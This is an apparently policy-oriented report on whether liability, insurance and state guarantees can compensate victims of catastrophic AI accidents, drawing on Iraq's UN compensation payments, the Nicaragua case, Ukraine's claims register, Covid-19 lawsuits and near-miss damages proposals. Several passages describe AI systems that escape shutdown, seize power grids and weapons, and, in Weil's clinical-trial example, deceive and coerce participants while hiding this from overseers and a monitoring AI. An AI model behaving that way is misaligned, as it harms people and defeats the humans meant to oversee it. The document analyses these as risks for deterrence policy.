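A state can pay a large international debt if other states force it to. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for the losses and set up the UN Compensation Commission to handle claims. The Commission received about 2.7 million claims totalling $352.5bn. It awarded $52.4bn to about 1.5 million claimants, and gave individuals priority over companies and governments.

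The money came from Iraq's oil exports. The Security Council took 30% of the revenue at first, then 25% from 2000 and 5% from 2003. Payments stopped in 2014, while Iraq was fighting the Islamic State group, and restarted in 2018 at a lower rate. Iraq paid the last instalment, for damage to Kuwait's oil industry, in January 2022, more than 31 years after the invasion. It had then paid every award in full.

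The awards came to only about 15% of the sum claimed because the Commission found many claims exaggerated or poorly supported. It based the awards on the losses, not on Iraq's ability to pay. Iraq's limited means mainly affected how long claimants had to wait.

Iraq's compensation payments are probably the best precedent for making a state pay, but they depended on unusual conditions. Iraq had lost a war, its guilt was obvious, and it had oil that foreigners wanted and whose sale the Security Council could control. The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, can veto any such resolution against themselves. All the money Iraq paid over three decades would also cover only about 1% of the $5tn loss in the running example.

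### Should a debt be allowed to cripple a country?

The money Iraq sent abroad could not be spent on hospitals or food at home, and many Iraqis were desperately poor in the 1990s. This raises the question of whether a state must pay for all the damage it has done if the payments would ruin its population.

In its 1996 draft on state responsibility, the International Law Commission proposed that reparation must never deprive a population of its means of subsistence. The Commission dropped that limit from the final version in 2001, which requires full reparation and makes no exception for a state that can't afford it.

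The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body that the two countries created after their war of 1998 to 2000, considered whether to limit its awards so that each government could still meet its people's basic needs. Both countries were among the poorest in the world, and each was claiming sums that were huge relative to the other's economy. The commission pointed to the main human rights covenants, under which "in no case may a people be deprived of its own means of subsistence." It decided that it didn't have to settle the question, because the damages it found proven were modest. In 2009 it awarded Ethiopia about $174m and Eritrea about $164m, which nearly cancelled out.

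In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the International Court of Justice left open whether a state's economic condition should reduce the compensation it owes. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sought more than $11bn from Uganda for an invasion and occupation that began in 1998. The Court awarded $325m, largely because the evidence didn't support more, and let Uganda pay in five annual instalments of $65m. The Court said it had no need to consider Uganda's economic condition further because Uganda could afford those payments.

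Martins Paparinskis, an international lawyer at University College London, thinks the law should limit the compensation a state owes. *A Case Against Crippling Compensation in International Law of State Responsibility* (2020) challenges the orthodox view that a state must pay in full, whatever this does to its economy and people. One argument for a limit is that a state's debt falls on people who may have had no say in the wrong, including children and those who opposed the government. There is also some precedent in the 1951 peace treaty with Japan, which accepted that the country couldn't make complete reparation for the war and maintain a viable economy.

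A limit on what a state must pay leaves the rest of the loss with the victims, who had no more say than the people the limit protects. The victims may also be poorer. The Congo, for instance, has a lower income per person than Uganda. Spreading the payments over many years, as Iraq and Uganda did, seems fairer where it's possible, because it protects the debtor's population without cancelling what the victims are owed. But it makes victims wait, and some die before they are paid.

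For the largest losses, the choice between these positions makes little practical difference, because the victims would go mostly uncompensated either way. A country that owes $100tn won't pay the full sum, whether or not the law requires it to. A legal limit would determine how much the country still formally owes and perhaps how much its population must sacrifice.

The cases of Iraq, Uganda, Eritrea and Ethiopia also involved wrongful acts by governments. A state that had properly supervised its AI developers would ordinarily pay for their accidents only if it had agreed to do so or volunteered.

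### What a state adds to the running example

Some proposals for AI liability borrow from nuclear law. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the leading developers should bear strict, exclusive and capped liability for catastrophes and events that could easily have become catastrophes, and be required to carry insurance. Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. If lawmakers set the cap well above what developers own and make them insure up to it, victims are better off than they would be under unlimited liability that a bankrupt developer could not pay.

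Trout also suggests that a cap far above, say, $200bn would probably reduce AI development without making developers more careful. That figure is already out of date, and on his reasoning the cap would now have to be well above $1tn. In the running example of a developer with $1tn and three possible accidents, payments of up to $200bn would cover $0.34bn of the $25.1bn in expected harm each year, about a quarter of what the company's own assets cover. Trout leaves uninsurable risks to government schemes.

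Suppose the developer's home state promises to pay whatever the developer can't, at home and abroad, and that together they can pay up to $10tn.

| Loss | Expected harm per year | Covered by the company alone | Covered with the state behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $0.1bn | $0.1bn | $0.1bn |
| $5tn | $5bn | $1bn | $5bn |
| $100tn | $20bn | $0.2bn | $2bn |
| Total | $25.1bn | $1.3bn | $7.1bn |

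Coverage rises from about 5% to about 28%. More than two-thirds of the increase comes from the $5tn accident, whose victims can now expect full payment. The richest countries could conceivably make a promise on that scale. The US Congress approved close to $5tn of relief during the Covid-19 pandemic, and investors lent the government much of the money.

In the $100tn accident, victims would still receive only a tenth of their losses, and this accident accounts for all of the remaining gap. To cover even half of the total expected harm, the state and company would together need about $37tn, more than the United States produces in a year. They would also have to raise the money just after the disaster, when tax revenue would have collapsed and lenders might have nothing to lend. A state's $10tn is therefore less dependable after an accident this large, when victims need it most.

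State backing also does not by itself make the company more careful, because the company's expected bill remains $1.3bn a year while the public takes on the other $5.8bn. A government that expected to pay might regulate developers more strictly to protect its budget. But if it expected to help only its own citizens, as the record of Chernobyl suggests it might, harm to foreigners would give it much less reason to do so.

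State backing also raises the question of whether the public should carry this risk. States backed nuclear power and pandemic vaccines partly because they wanted everyone to benefit. Tran points out that private companies are developing AI mainly for profit, so a public guarantee could leave taxpayers with the losses while shareholders keep the gains. A treaty with high minimum sums, like those of the Paris Convention, could also exclude poorer countries that couldn't provide the money.

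Governments may end up carrying much of the risk anyway. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that they can't credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help. A government that will probably have to pay later has a financial reason to collect money from developers now, and Trout proposes risk-based fees. But he says in a footnote that this reason doesn't apply to existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, because governments could not be made to pay for those either.

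## What becomes of a claim when courts and states do not survive, or cannot enforce it?

In the running example, a developer and its home state could together cover $7.1bn of the $25.1bn in expected annual harm, but only if they handed over everything they had. A determined defendant can refuse to pay, and a large enough disaster could destroy the courts, the evidence, the defendant and the victims.

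### A state that refuses to pay

In the early 1980s the United States armed and financed the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and had mines laid near Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice in April 1984. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction and lost, partly because of a declaration the United States had made in 1946. In January 1985 it announced that it would take no further part in the case, according to the Court's overview, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. Later that year it gave notice that it was withdrawing the 1946 declaration.

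The Court continued the case without the United States. In June 1986 it held that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, intervened in its affairs and interrupted peaceful shipping, and that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation for all the injury this caused. The Court would set the amount later if the two governments couldn't agree on one.

Under the UN Charter, a state that wins at the Court can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, and Nicaragua went to the Council that October. According to the UN record of the debate, a speaker defending American policy argued that nothing in the Charter can create "consent to jurisdiction where none exists", and mentioned that President Reagan had just signed a law authorising more help for the rebels. A draft resolution called for "full and immediate compliance" with the judgment. Eleven members voted for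 it and three abstained, but the United States vetoed it.

Nicaragua filed its case on the amount of compensation in March 1988. In June 1990 the registrar of the International Court of Justice asked both sides about a date for hearings. The United States didn't reply, and Nicaragua, whose government had just changed, said it could not decide for some months. In a September 1991 letter, Nicaragua renounced "all further right of action based on the case", according to the Court's order closing the case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1991). The United States welcomed the decision. *Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States* notes that the letter cited agreements between the two countries to support Nicaragua's economic development.

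Nicaragua never received compensation, according to Americas Quarterly. Daniel Ortega, who led the country during the war and later returned to power, once proposed a referendum on demanding $17bn. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023) reported that his government told the UN in 2023 that Nicaragua had never waived the debt. A state can perhaps give up a lawsuit without giving up its claim to the debt, but no court is available to decide whether Nicaragua did.

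This is a hard case for liability, since the harm was deliberate and the defendant was a superpower during the Cold War. A government whose AI developer had caused an accident might be more willing to pay, as the Soviet Union was, up to a point, after Cosmos 954. The claim may also have helped Nicaragua get its development agreements. But Nicaragua collected nothing under the judgment, even though a court had ruled in its favour and the debtor could easily afford to pay.

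A company has no veto, and foreign courts can seize any property it has within their reach. But most of a developer's assets may be in its home country, where victims would need local courts to enforce a foreign judgment. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments in such cases, though he concedes that it may not be feasible. He also thinks private claims would start to fail if governments nationalised AI as it became more powerful. Victims would then be suing a state, as Nicaragua did.

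### Losing the debtor or the evidence

A state that owes compensation can cease to exist before anyone claims it. The Soviet Union dissolved within six years of the Chernobyl accident, so a government that had waited to see the long-term effects before claiming would have lost its defendant. Russia took over the Soviet Union's foreign debts, but the ruined reactor was by then in independent Ukraine, and international law has no settled rule for dividing a dissolved state's responsibility for past harm. When Hungary and Slovakia went to court over a Danube dam project in the 1990s, the judges could hold Slovakia responsible for what Czechoslovakia had done because both sides had agreed that Slovakia was the successor. A claimant can't count on such an agreement, especially before anyone has fixed the amount owed.

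Courts also need evidence. After Cosmos 954, Canada could account for its search spending to the cent. Someone whose house burned down along with the land registry, the bank's records and the insurer's office would find it much harder to prove what they had owned. A claims body can accept weaker proof. The UN Compensation Commission, for example, paid fixed sums to people who could show that they had been forced to leave Iraq or Kuwait, but it still needed officials to process the claims and a source of money.

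AI could also make a defendant impossible to coerce even if every court survived. A government or company might use advanced AI to gain such a military advantage that no other country dared to seize its property. Or an AI system might take control of power grids and weapons, and its developer might be unable to shut it down. Judges could still rule against the defendant, as they did in 1986, but they could not enforce the ruling. Even a developer that wanted to pay might no longer control its own money.

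### The value of a debt that nobody can collect

Weil uses the term "uninsurable" for risks of catastrophes too large to compensate in practice. He argues that an award for such a catastrophe would be unenforceable, either because it would bankrupt the defendant or because the legal system would no longer function. The running example already includes the limit on what the defendant owns. To include the survival of the legal system, the calculation needs one more term:

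effective liability = the sum, over all possible harms, of *p* × *q* × min(*L*, *y*)

Here *p* is the probability of the harm, and *q* is the chance that, if it happens, victims can get an award and enforce it. The last term is the smaller of the loss, *L*, and the payer's assets, *y*. The value of *q* can be low even if no single obstacle looks serious. If a claim has an 80% chance of getting past each of four obstacles in turn, its chance of getting past all four is 41%.

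The earlier calculations assumed that *q* was 100% for every accident. Suppose instead that courts and governments have a 50% chance of surviving the $100tn accident and being able to make and enforce an award. With $10tn available from the company and its home state, the expected payment for that accident falls from $2bn a year to $1bn. Total coverage falls from $7.1bn to $6.1bn, or about 24% of the expected harm.

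The drop is fairly small because $10tn would have paid for only a tenth of the largest loss. Outright refusal to pay could reduce coverage more. If foreigners suffered half the harm from the $5tn accident and had only a 20% chance of collecting, coverage would fall by $2bn.

The survival of courts matters much more if someone tries to solve the problem by finding a richer payer.

| Chance that institutions survive the $100tn accident | Expected harm covered per year, payer with $10tn | Expected harm covered per year, payer with unlimited money |
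|---|---|---|
| 100% | $7.1bn | $25.1bn |
| 50% | $6.1bn | $15.1bn |
| 0% | $5.1bn | $5.1bn |

If institutions have a 50% chance of surviving, even a payer with unlimited money covers only 60% of the expected harm. If they are certain to collapse, it covers 20%, the same as a payer with $10tn. So the failure of courts is a separate problem from the shortage of money, and a bigger guarantee can't fix it.

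The risk that courts will not survive also weakens the incentive to be careful. A precaution that halved the chance of the $100tn accident would prevent $10bn of expected harm a year. If courts were sure to survive, it would save a party able to pay at most $10tn about $1bn a year in expected damages. At a 50% chance of survival, it would save $0.5bn. If no court could survive, it would save nothing, even if lawmakers multiplied the damages by a thousand.

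Liability can even give a company a lower expected bill for a worse accident. On its own, a company with $1tn faces an expected bill of $0.1bn a year for the $100tn accident, given the 50% chance that courts survive. A safeguard that limited the damage to $5tn and left the courts intact would double that bill to $0.2bn, because the victims could be sure of taking everything the company owned.

A sane board wouldn't refuse the safeguard for that reason, because a general collapse would probably ruin the owners too. But the board would be cautious because of that risk, not because of liability law.

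### Building a court afterwards

Defenders of liability can reply that a court can be created after the harm. The Security Council set up a commission for claims against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait, and Eritrea and Ethiopia created one after their war. Ukraine is testing whether other states can create one while the debtor, Russia, is undefeated, hostile and able to veto any action by the Security Council.

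The Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe created in 2023, began taking claims in April 2024. *In the digital realm of the “RD4U”* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the register had received about 200,000 claims by mid-November 2026. It now accepts claims in all 43 of its categories, which range from the death of a relative to environmental damage. The register only records claims and checks that they are eligible. A separate claims commission is supposed to value each claim, and a compensation fund to pay it.

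The compensation commission for Ukraine doesn't exist yet. Thirty-four states and the European Union signed its founding treaty on the day it opened for signature in December 2025, but the commission needs 25 ratifications and enough money to start work. ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026) reported ten ratifications at the start of October. In late November Ukraine's foreign minister said the commission needed thirteen more, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Special Tribunal on Russian aggression needs 6 more ratifications to launch*.

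Even a working commission would have trouble getting its awards paid. Under Article 21 of the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025), Russia is expected to fund the awards, and no other member is required to. Claimants can't enforce an award in a member's courts unless that country's law expressly allows it. Nobody has yet set up the compensation fund. Ukraine's representative to the Council of Europe, Mykola Tochytskyi, said people expect "at least a first real payment" and that trust in the system won't grow until they see one.

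The most promising source of money is the Russian central bank's reserves in Europe, which Ukraine wants to be the main source of compensation. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) reports that Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions, has about €204bn of them, and that the EU decided in December 2025 to keep Russia's assets immobilised indefinitely. Fakti.bg's *The EU Will Keep Russian Assets Frozen Until Moscow Pays Reparations* reports that the EU has reserved the right to use them to repay its loans to Ukraine if Russia refuses to pay reparations. The EU hasn't confiscated them, and Russia's central bank is suing Euroclear in a Russian court.

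In November Euroclear told the European Parliament that it had seen "no viable suggestions" for using the Russian assets (Powers, 2026, *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*).

Ukraine's experience partly supports the reply. It shows that states can create a forum after the harm has begun and without the debtor's consent, whereas Nicaragua never obtained one to enforce its judgment. That raises *q* above zero, but a developer deciding today how much to spend on safety would still discount a court that might never exist.

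But the effort has depended on things that a larger catastrophe could destroy. Ukraine's government survived. Its citizens file their claims through Diia, the state's digital platform, according to Mayer Brown's *International Claims Commission To Be Established For Ukraine Reparations* (2026), and since 2022 a national register has recorded damaged and destroyed property. Forty-four states and the EU were rich enough, and far enough from the worst of the damage, to join the international register. Russia had also left reserves where other governments could freeze them, and these are worth €204bn only because the financial system that holds them still works.

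### Collapse and extinction

If institutions collapse but people survive, claims might become enforceable again. Survivors could rebuild courts, copies of records might turn up in other countries, and a successor government might accept an old debt. Governments could make this more likely by storing land and company records abroad in advance and agreeing on who would hear claims if national courts failed.

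The threat of liability would still lose most of its deterrent effect if payment took decades. Iraq finished paying compensation more than 31 years after it invaded Kuwait, even though it had oil to sell. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar due in 50 years is worth about nine cents today. If victims of the $100tn accident had to wait that long, the $1bn a year that the company and state could expect to pay would be worth only about $90m a year today, and few companies last 50 years anyway.

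Extinction ends claims permanently. When someone dies in an ordinary accident, a relative or the estate can sue. If everyone died, nobody would be left to sue or receive the money, so *q* would be exactly zero. Better treaties, richer defendants and backup archives couldn't raise it. If a catastrophe left people alive but permanently under the control of an AI system, *q* would also be at or near zero, because no court could act on the survivors' claims.

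If a catastrophe would leave no court or state able to enforce a claim, payment can influence a developer or reach the people at risk only if it is made beforehand. Weil proposes that courts charge developers for uninsurable risks when a smaller accident reveals them.

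## What changes when every state is harmed at once?

A catastrophe could make every state poorer even if all their courts and governments survived. More than forty states can help Ukraine record its losses because the war did most of its damage outside their borders. Japan could pay for Fukushima because the rest of its economy kept working. After a disaster that hurt every country, no state would be so well placed to help or pay, and it would be less clear who could claim against whom.

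### Why pooling stops working

Compensation moves money to people who were hurt from people who were hurt less or not at all, but it doesn't undo the loss. Insurance does the same under an agreement made in advance.

Suppose 100 countries each have a 1% chance every year of losing $100bn, and each pays $1bn a year into a shared fund. If the losses are independent, one country a year suffers a loss on average, and a year's premiums cover one loss. Two or more countries would suffer losses in roughly a quarter of years, but the fund could cover the extra losses with reserves from years without any.

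Now suppose all 100 countries would suffer the loss together, again with a 1% chance each year. Each country's expected loss is still $1bn a year. But the disaster would cost $10tn in total, and that year's premiums would cover only 1% of it, so each country would get back just the $1bn it had paid in that year. Even if the fund had saved for a century and held the full $10tn, each country would only be withdrawing its own savings.

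Most real risks lie somewhere between these extremes. If a fund has *n* members, each member's loss has variance *σ*², and any two members' losses have correlation *ρ*, then the variance of the average loss is

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

When *ρ* is zero, the risk per member approaches zero as the fund grows, but when *ρ* is one, adding members does not reduce it. For values in between, the variance never falls below *ρσ*², however many countries join.

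One country can borrow abroad and repay over decades, but the world as a whole has nobody to borrow from. After a global disaster, governments could only move the remaining resources around, or use up buildings and machines without replacing them.

The accident would also leave the payer poorer. In the running example, the developer and its home state could together pay up to $10tn, and courts had a 50% chance of surviving the $100tn accident. Suppose that accident also cut what the two could pay by 60%, to $4tn. The expected payment for it would fall from $1bn a year to $0.4bn, and total expected payments would fall from $6.1bn a year to $5.5bn, about 22% of the expected harm. For the $100tn accident alone, expected payments would cover only 2% of the expected harm.

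Global harm gives the state of origin a reason for caution that it lacks when all the damage falls abroad. Suppose a quarter of the $100tn loss would fall on its own people. Halving the chance of the accident would spare them $2.5bn of expected harm a year, but save the state and the developer only $0.2bn in expected compensation. A government that understood the risk would therefore have a much stronger reason to prevent the accident from the harm to its own people than from any foreign claim. But it could still ignore the three-quarters of the harm that would fall on everyone else, and the developer's shareholders would personally bear too little of the loss for it to influence them much.

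### When some countries lose more than others

Global harms rarely affect all countries equally, so a less damaged country could still pay a more damaged one. Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, points to countries' starkly unequal access to vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. Rising seas threaten Tuvalu far more than Switzerland. A pathogen designed with the help of AI would probably kill more people in countries with weak hospitals.

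Suppose two countries each produce 100 units of income, and a disaster costs one of them 10 and the other 50. Together they have 140 left, and payments between them cannot change that total. If the luckier country paid the other 20, both would have 70. That could do a great deal of good, since money matters more to people who have little left. But full compensation would take a payment of 50, which would leave the luckier country with only 40.

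Payments after a global disaster are therefore possible, but they share out the loss and cannot compensate everyone in full. Victims also need a reason why the luckier country owes them money. Liability may provide one if that country caused the disaster, but if it was a bystander, the victims would have to appeal to fairness or to an earlier agreement. Such an agreement would be a kind of mutual insurance, and states would be most willing to sign it before they knew which of them would be lucky.

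### Damage to places that no state owns

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention and 2006 principles on compensation cover only harm that occurs in another state's territory or in other places under that state's jurisdiction or control.

The commentary on the 2001 articles applies this limit to the sea. The articles cover an activity on the high seas if it damages another state's territory, and an activity on land if it damages another state's ships or platforms at sea. But the high seas belong to no state. If a toxic spill there corroded a foreign ship and killed the fish around it, only the damage to the ship would count. Harm to the deep seabed or outer space is excluded for the same reason.

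According to the commentary, the Commission wanted to distinguish clearly between the state of origin of an activity and the state that suffers harm from it. In a global disaster, the state of origin is also a victim, but its own citizens' losses are not transboundary harm, so those citizens would have to rely on their country's domestic law.

Most of the AI disasters that people fear would mainly harm people and property within states, so the liability gap for the global commons would be a fairly small problem in those cases. A pandemic that reached every country would cause transboundary harm in all of them except the state of origin. The gap would matter more if an AI system ruined something that states share, such as ocean fisheries or satellite orbits.

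In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea suggested a way to fill part of this gap. It said that any party to the UN's law of the sea convention might be entitled to claim compensation for damage to the high seas and the seabed, because states owe everyone a duty to protect these areas.

### Who can sue over a duty owed to everyone?

An obligation *erga omnes* (Latin for "towards all") is a duty that a state owes to all other states together. In 1970, the International Court of Justice gave the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery as examples.

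The Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from its articles on prevention, set out which states can complain about a breach. An injured state can claim full reparation, including money. If a duty is owed to everyone, a state usually counts as injured only if the breach "specially affects" it. According to the commentary, this means the breach must affect that state differently from states in general.

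Other states can complain too, but they can't claim money for themselves. They can ask the wrongdoer to stop, guarantee that it won't repeat the breach, and pay reparation to the injured states or to whoever else the duty protects. The Gambia, which had suffered no injury itself, sued Myanmar in 2019 over its treatment of the Rohingya, and in 2022 the Court let the case go ahead.

Read literally, the rule would mean that if a disaster hurt all states equally, none would count as specially affected, because none would stand out from the rest. A court would probably avoid this result, because each state could also rely on the older duty not to harm another state's territory, which is owed to each victim individually. But the rules are plainly designed for cases in which most states are unharmed and speak up for the few that were harmed.

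A duty owed to everyone could be more useful before a disaster than after one. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that human rights law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about the size of that risk. If states owe that duty to one another, any of them could demand that a careless government change course before anyone was hurt. The state making the demand would still need a court with jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

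### The 2025 climate opinion

The Court has already had to consider climate change, a harm with many victims and many causes. The UN General Assembly asked it what legal consequences states face if they have significantly harmed the climate. The Assembly singled out small island states that are "injured or specially affected" in its question, which is reproduced in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025).

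The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. It held that states owe their duties to protect the climate, including the general duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, to the international community as a whole, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains. A state that breaches these duties must stop and make full reparation to injured states. The Court kept the usual rule that uninjured states can't claim reparation for themselves, as a legal summary on Mondaq notes.

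The Court found that the ordinary rules still apply to climate change, despite the number of states involved. Each injured state can separately invoke the responsibility of every state whose wrongful act contributed to the damage. The Court also considered it scientifically possible to work out each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present.

A claimant must still show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its injury. The Court separated the question of whether climate change caused a particular event or trend, such as a drought, from the question of how much of the resulting damage is attributable to a particular state. It left both to be answered case by case and gave no formula for dividing compensation among the responsible states.

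A claim doesn't fail in law just because the harm is global, which gives defenders of liability some support. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025) goes further and argues that the rules can matter even where courts can't easily enforce them. States negotiate with the law in mind, so clearer rules on who is responsible for climate damage would strengthen vulnerable countries' bargaining position in talks with large emitters.

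The same article also shows why those countries have had so little success. States agreed to strict liability for nuclear accidents, oil pollution and space objects. But large emitters, rich and poor, refused it for greenhouse gases because they thought industrialising required accepting the damage. Governments that expect large gains from AI may well think the same about its harms.

The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright points out that the opinion is not binding. A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* quotes the Court's description of the questions as "more than a legal problem".

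Responsibility for an AI disaster might be simpler to assign than responsibility for climate change, because the disaster could start with a single developer. If several developers contributed, it could be harder, because there is no common unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide for measuring each one's share. Sayapin argues that harm from AI often comes from many interacting systems, so lawyers can still name a responsible party, but the link between the harm and any one decision is weak. He also mentions the 2017 NotPetya malware, which targeted Ukraine but spread and did billions of dollars of damage to companies around the world. Investigating such an attack can take months, and even then governments may not agree on who was behind it.

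### Who paid for Covid-19?

The Covid-19 pandemic is the closest recent example of a sudden harm to every state. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that the pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8tn in lost output by the end of 2024. The World Health Organization estimated that there were about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

Whether the COVID-19 virus first reached people from animals or through a laboratory accident is still disputed. A claim against China might concern laboratory safety if there was an accident, or slow reporting of the outbreak if the virus came from animals. Either way, the claimant would have to separate the effect of China's conduct from the effect of its own government's decisions on testing, lockdowns and hospitals.

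No state has taken China to an international court over the pandemic. Countries mostly bore their own losses, apart from modest schemes such as the World Bank's pandemic bonds. Plaintiffs have sued mainly in the United States, where they have filed almost 30 lawsuits against China and Chinese bodies since 2020, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025).

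Missouri's lawsuit has got furthest. In April 2020 the state sued China, the Chinese Communist Party and seven other Chinese bodies. It claimed they had created a public nuisance, carried on an abnormally dangerous activity, allowed the virus to spread and hoarded protective equipment such as masks. China called the suit "very absurd" (Fortune, 2025) and didn't appear in court.

American law gives foreign states immunity from most lawsuits, and the trial judge dismissed all four claims. An appeal court revived only the hoarding claim. The law makes an exception for commercial activity, and the court reasoned that buying up masks is something a private business could do. The claims about the spread of the virus itself, which most resemble a claim for transboundary harm, never reached trial.

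Missouri then recast the hoarding claim as a breach of competition law, which allows a court to triple the damages. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit* explains how the judge calculated the damages in March 2025. Missouri's expert estimated the state's loss of tax revenue from hoarding at $8.04bn between 2020 and 2051. The judge added about $123m that the state had spent on extra equipment, then tripled the sum to $24.49bn.

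The blog calls these calculations "fanciful". The judgment doesn't discuss causation, although Missouri was among the last states to tell people to stay at home, which could also have affected its losses. The law may not even permit triple damages against a foreign state. The Missouri Attorney General's Office has presented the ruling as proof that China caused and worsened the pandemic, but nobody had appeared in court to contest the state's evidence.

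Mississippi won a judgment of more than $25bn in November 2025. Most of it was a penalty of $1,000 for each of about 20.8 million masks, gloves and other items.

Collecting the money is harder still, because a foreign state's property has broader immunity from seizure than the state has from being sued. Missouri can seize the Chinese state's property only if China used it for the commercial activity behind the claim, in this case hoarding masks. Missouri has talked of taking Chinese-owned farmland, but land owned by a private Chinese company doesn't belong to the Chinese government. According to the blog, it is "highly unlikely that Missouri will ever see a penny".

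Missouri appears to have collected nothing so far. Chiang Rai Times' *China Hires Top U.S. Law Firm to Fight $24.5 Billion COVID-19 Ruling* (2026) reported in September that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the government of Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, had asked the court to throw out the judgment.

Chinese plaintiffs, including the city of Wuhan and its virology institute, have also sued Missouri, accusing the state of damaging their reputations with false claims about the pandemic. Reuters' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026) reported in November that a Wuhan court had begun hearing the case, and that the plaintiffs were said to be seeking 356.44bn yuan ($53.44bn). If they won in full and both judgments stood, Missouri would on paper owe about $29bn more than it was owed.

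Other countries could bring similar claims against the United States. The lawyer Ted Folkman, whom the blog quotes, points out that critics accused the United States and other Western countries of hoarding vaccines in 2021, and asks whether they should have had to answer for it in a Chinese court. In a global disaster, most governments are victims that may also have made it worse for others.

The Missouri judgment also gives a rough idea of how large full liability to the whole world would be. Missouri has about 6.2 million people, so the award comes to nearly $4,000 each. If China owed the same amount to everyone outside its borders, the total would be about $27tn, more than its economy produces in a year. Without the tripling of damages, the total would be about $9tn.

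## Can liability, insurance or regulation act before the catastrophe?

After a catastrophe, the developer may be bankrupt and the courts closed. Some defenders of liability therefore want to make developers pay for near misses, when the developer still has money and victims can still sue. A near miss here is a harm small enough to compensate but caused in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe. The victims would recover their own losses plus punitive damages, which would depend on how much worse the harm could have been.

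### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the simplest version in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson worries about this less than some people do, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. He points out that many things must go wrong together for the scenario to happen, so there should be many more incidents in which only some of them go wrong, such as an AI system that tries to hide its plans and fails.

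His formula for the damages is

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

- *D* is the damages the AI system's owner must pay.
- *H* is the harm the victims suffered.
- *M* is a fixed sum, greater than zero.
- *F* is a multiplier, greater than one.
- *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm.

The eight conditions are that the system improved itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had owners who monitored it negligently, had values that changed greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, and stole property.

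Lawmakers would choose *M* and *F*, and Hanson doesn't suggest values. Suppose *M* is $10m and *F* is 3, and an AI agent deceives people and causes $10m of harm while its owner neglects to monitor it. Three conditions apply, so the owner pays ($10m + $10m) × 3³, or $540m. A fourth condition would triple that to $1.62bn, and all eight would bring it to $131bn. Because *M* is added to the harm, the owner would still owe about $66bn if all eight conditions applied but the harm was negligible.

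Hanson would make this liability strict, since nobody knows how much care is enough, and would require owners to carry insurance. He later added that most of the extra money should go to a more diffuse recipient than the victims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people predicting that AI will kill everyone, said the scheme might help if enforced worldwide.

### Weil's clinical trial

Weil would base the damages on an estimate of the risk itself. He imagines an AI system that has to run a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it uses deception and coercion, and hides this from its human overseers and another AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue.

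Suppose 100 participants have each suffered $100,000 of harm, or $10m in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1tn of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is 0.2% of $1tn, or $2bn. Weil would therefore award $2bn in punitive damages, or $20m to each participant on top of the $100,000.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil called Hanson's formula fairly arbitrary. It gives all eight conditions equal weight, and several are matters of degree, so a court would have to decide how to treat a system that had improved itself slightly. Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts it would reduce that discretion much. He would accept a fixed formula in legislation if someone found one that tracked the risk well.

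Both proposals are mainly meant to deter. In Weil's example, 100 people receive $20m each for a danger that threatened a great many others, who receive nothing. If most of the money went to a wider group, as Hanson suggests, near-miss damages would start to resemble advance compensation for a catastrophe.

### How often would there be a near miss?

A $2bn award makes the developer bear the whole $2bn risk only if a near miss is certain. If there were a 10% chance of one, the developer would expect to pay only $200m, so the award would have to be $20bn. Economists reason the same way about other punitive damages, arguing that wrongdoers who pay in only one case out of ten should pay ten times the harm.

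In the running example, a company with $1tn to lose creates $25.1bn in expected harm each year. If courts are sure to survive, it expects to pay $1.3bn of that, and near-miss damages would have to cover the other $23.8bn.

| Chance of a near miss per year | Award needed | Expected payment per year by a company with $1tn |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $238bn | $23.8bn |
| 1% | $2.4tn | $10bn |
| 0.1% | $23.8tn | $1bn |

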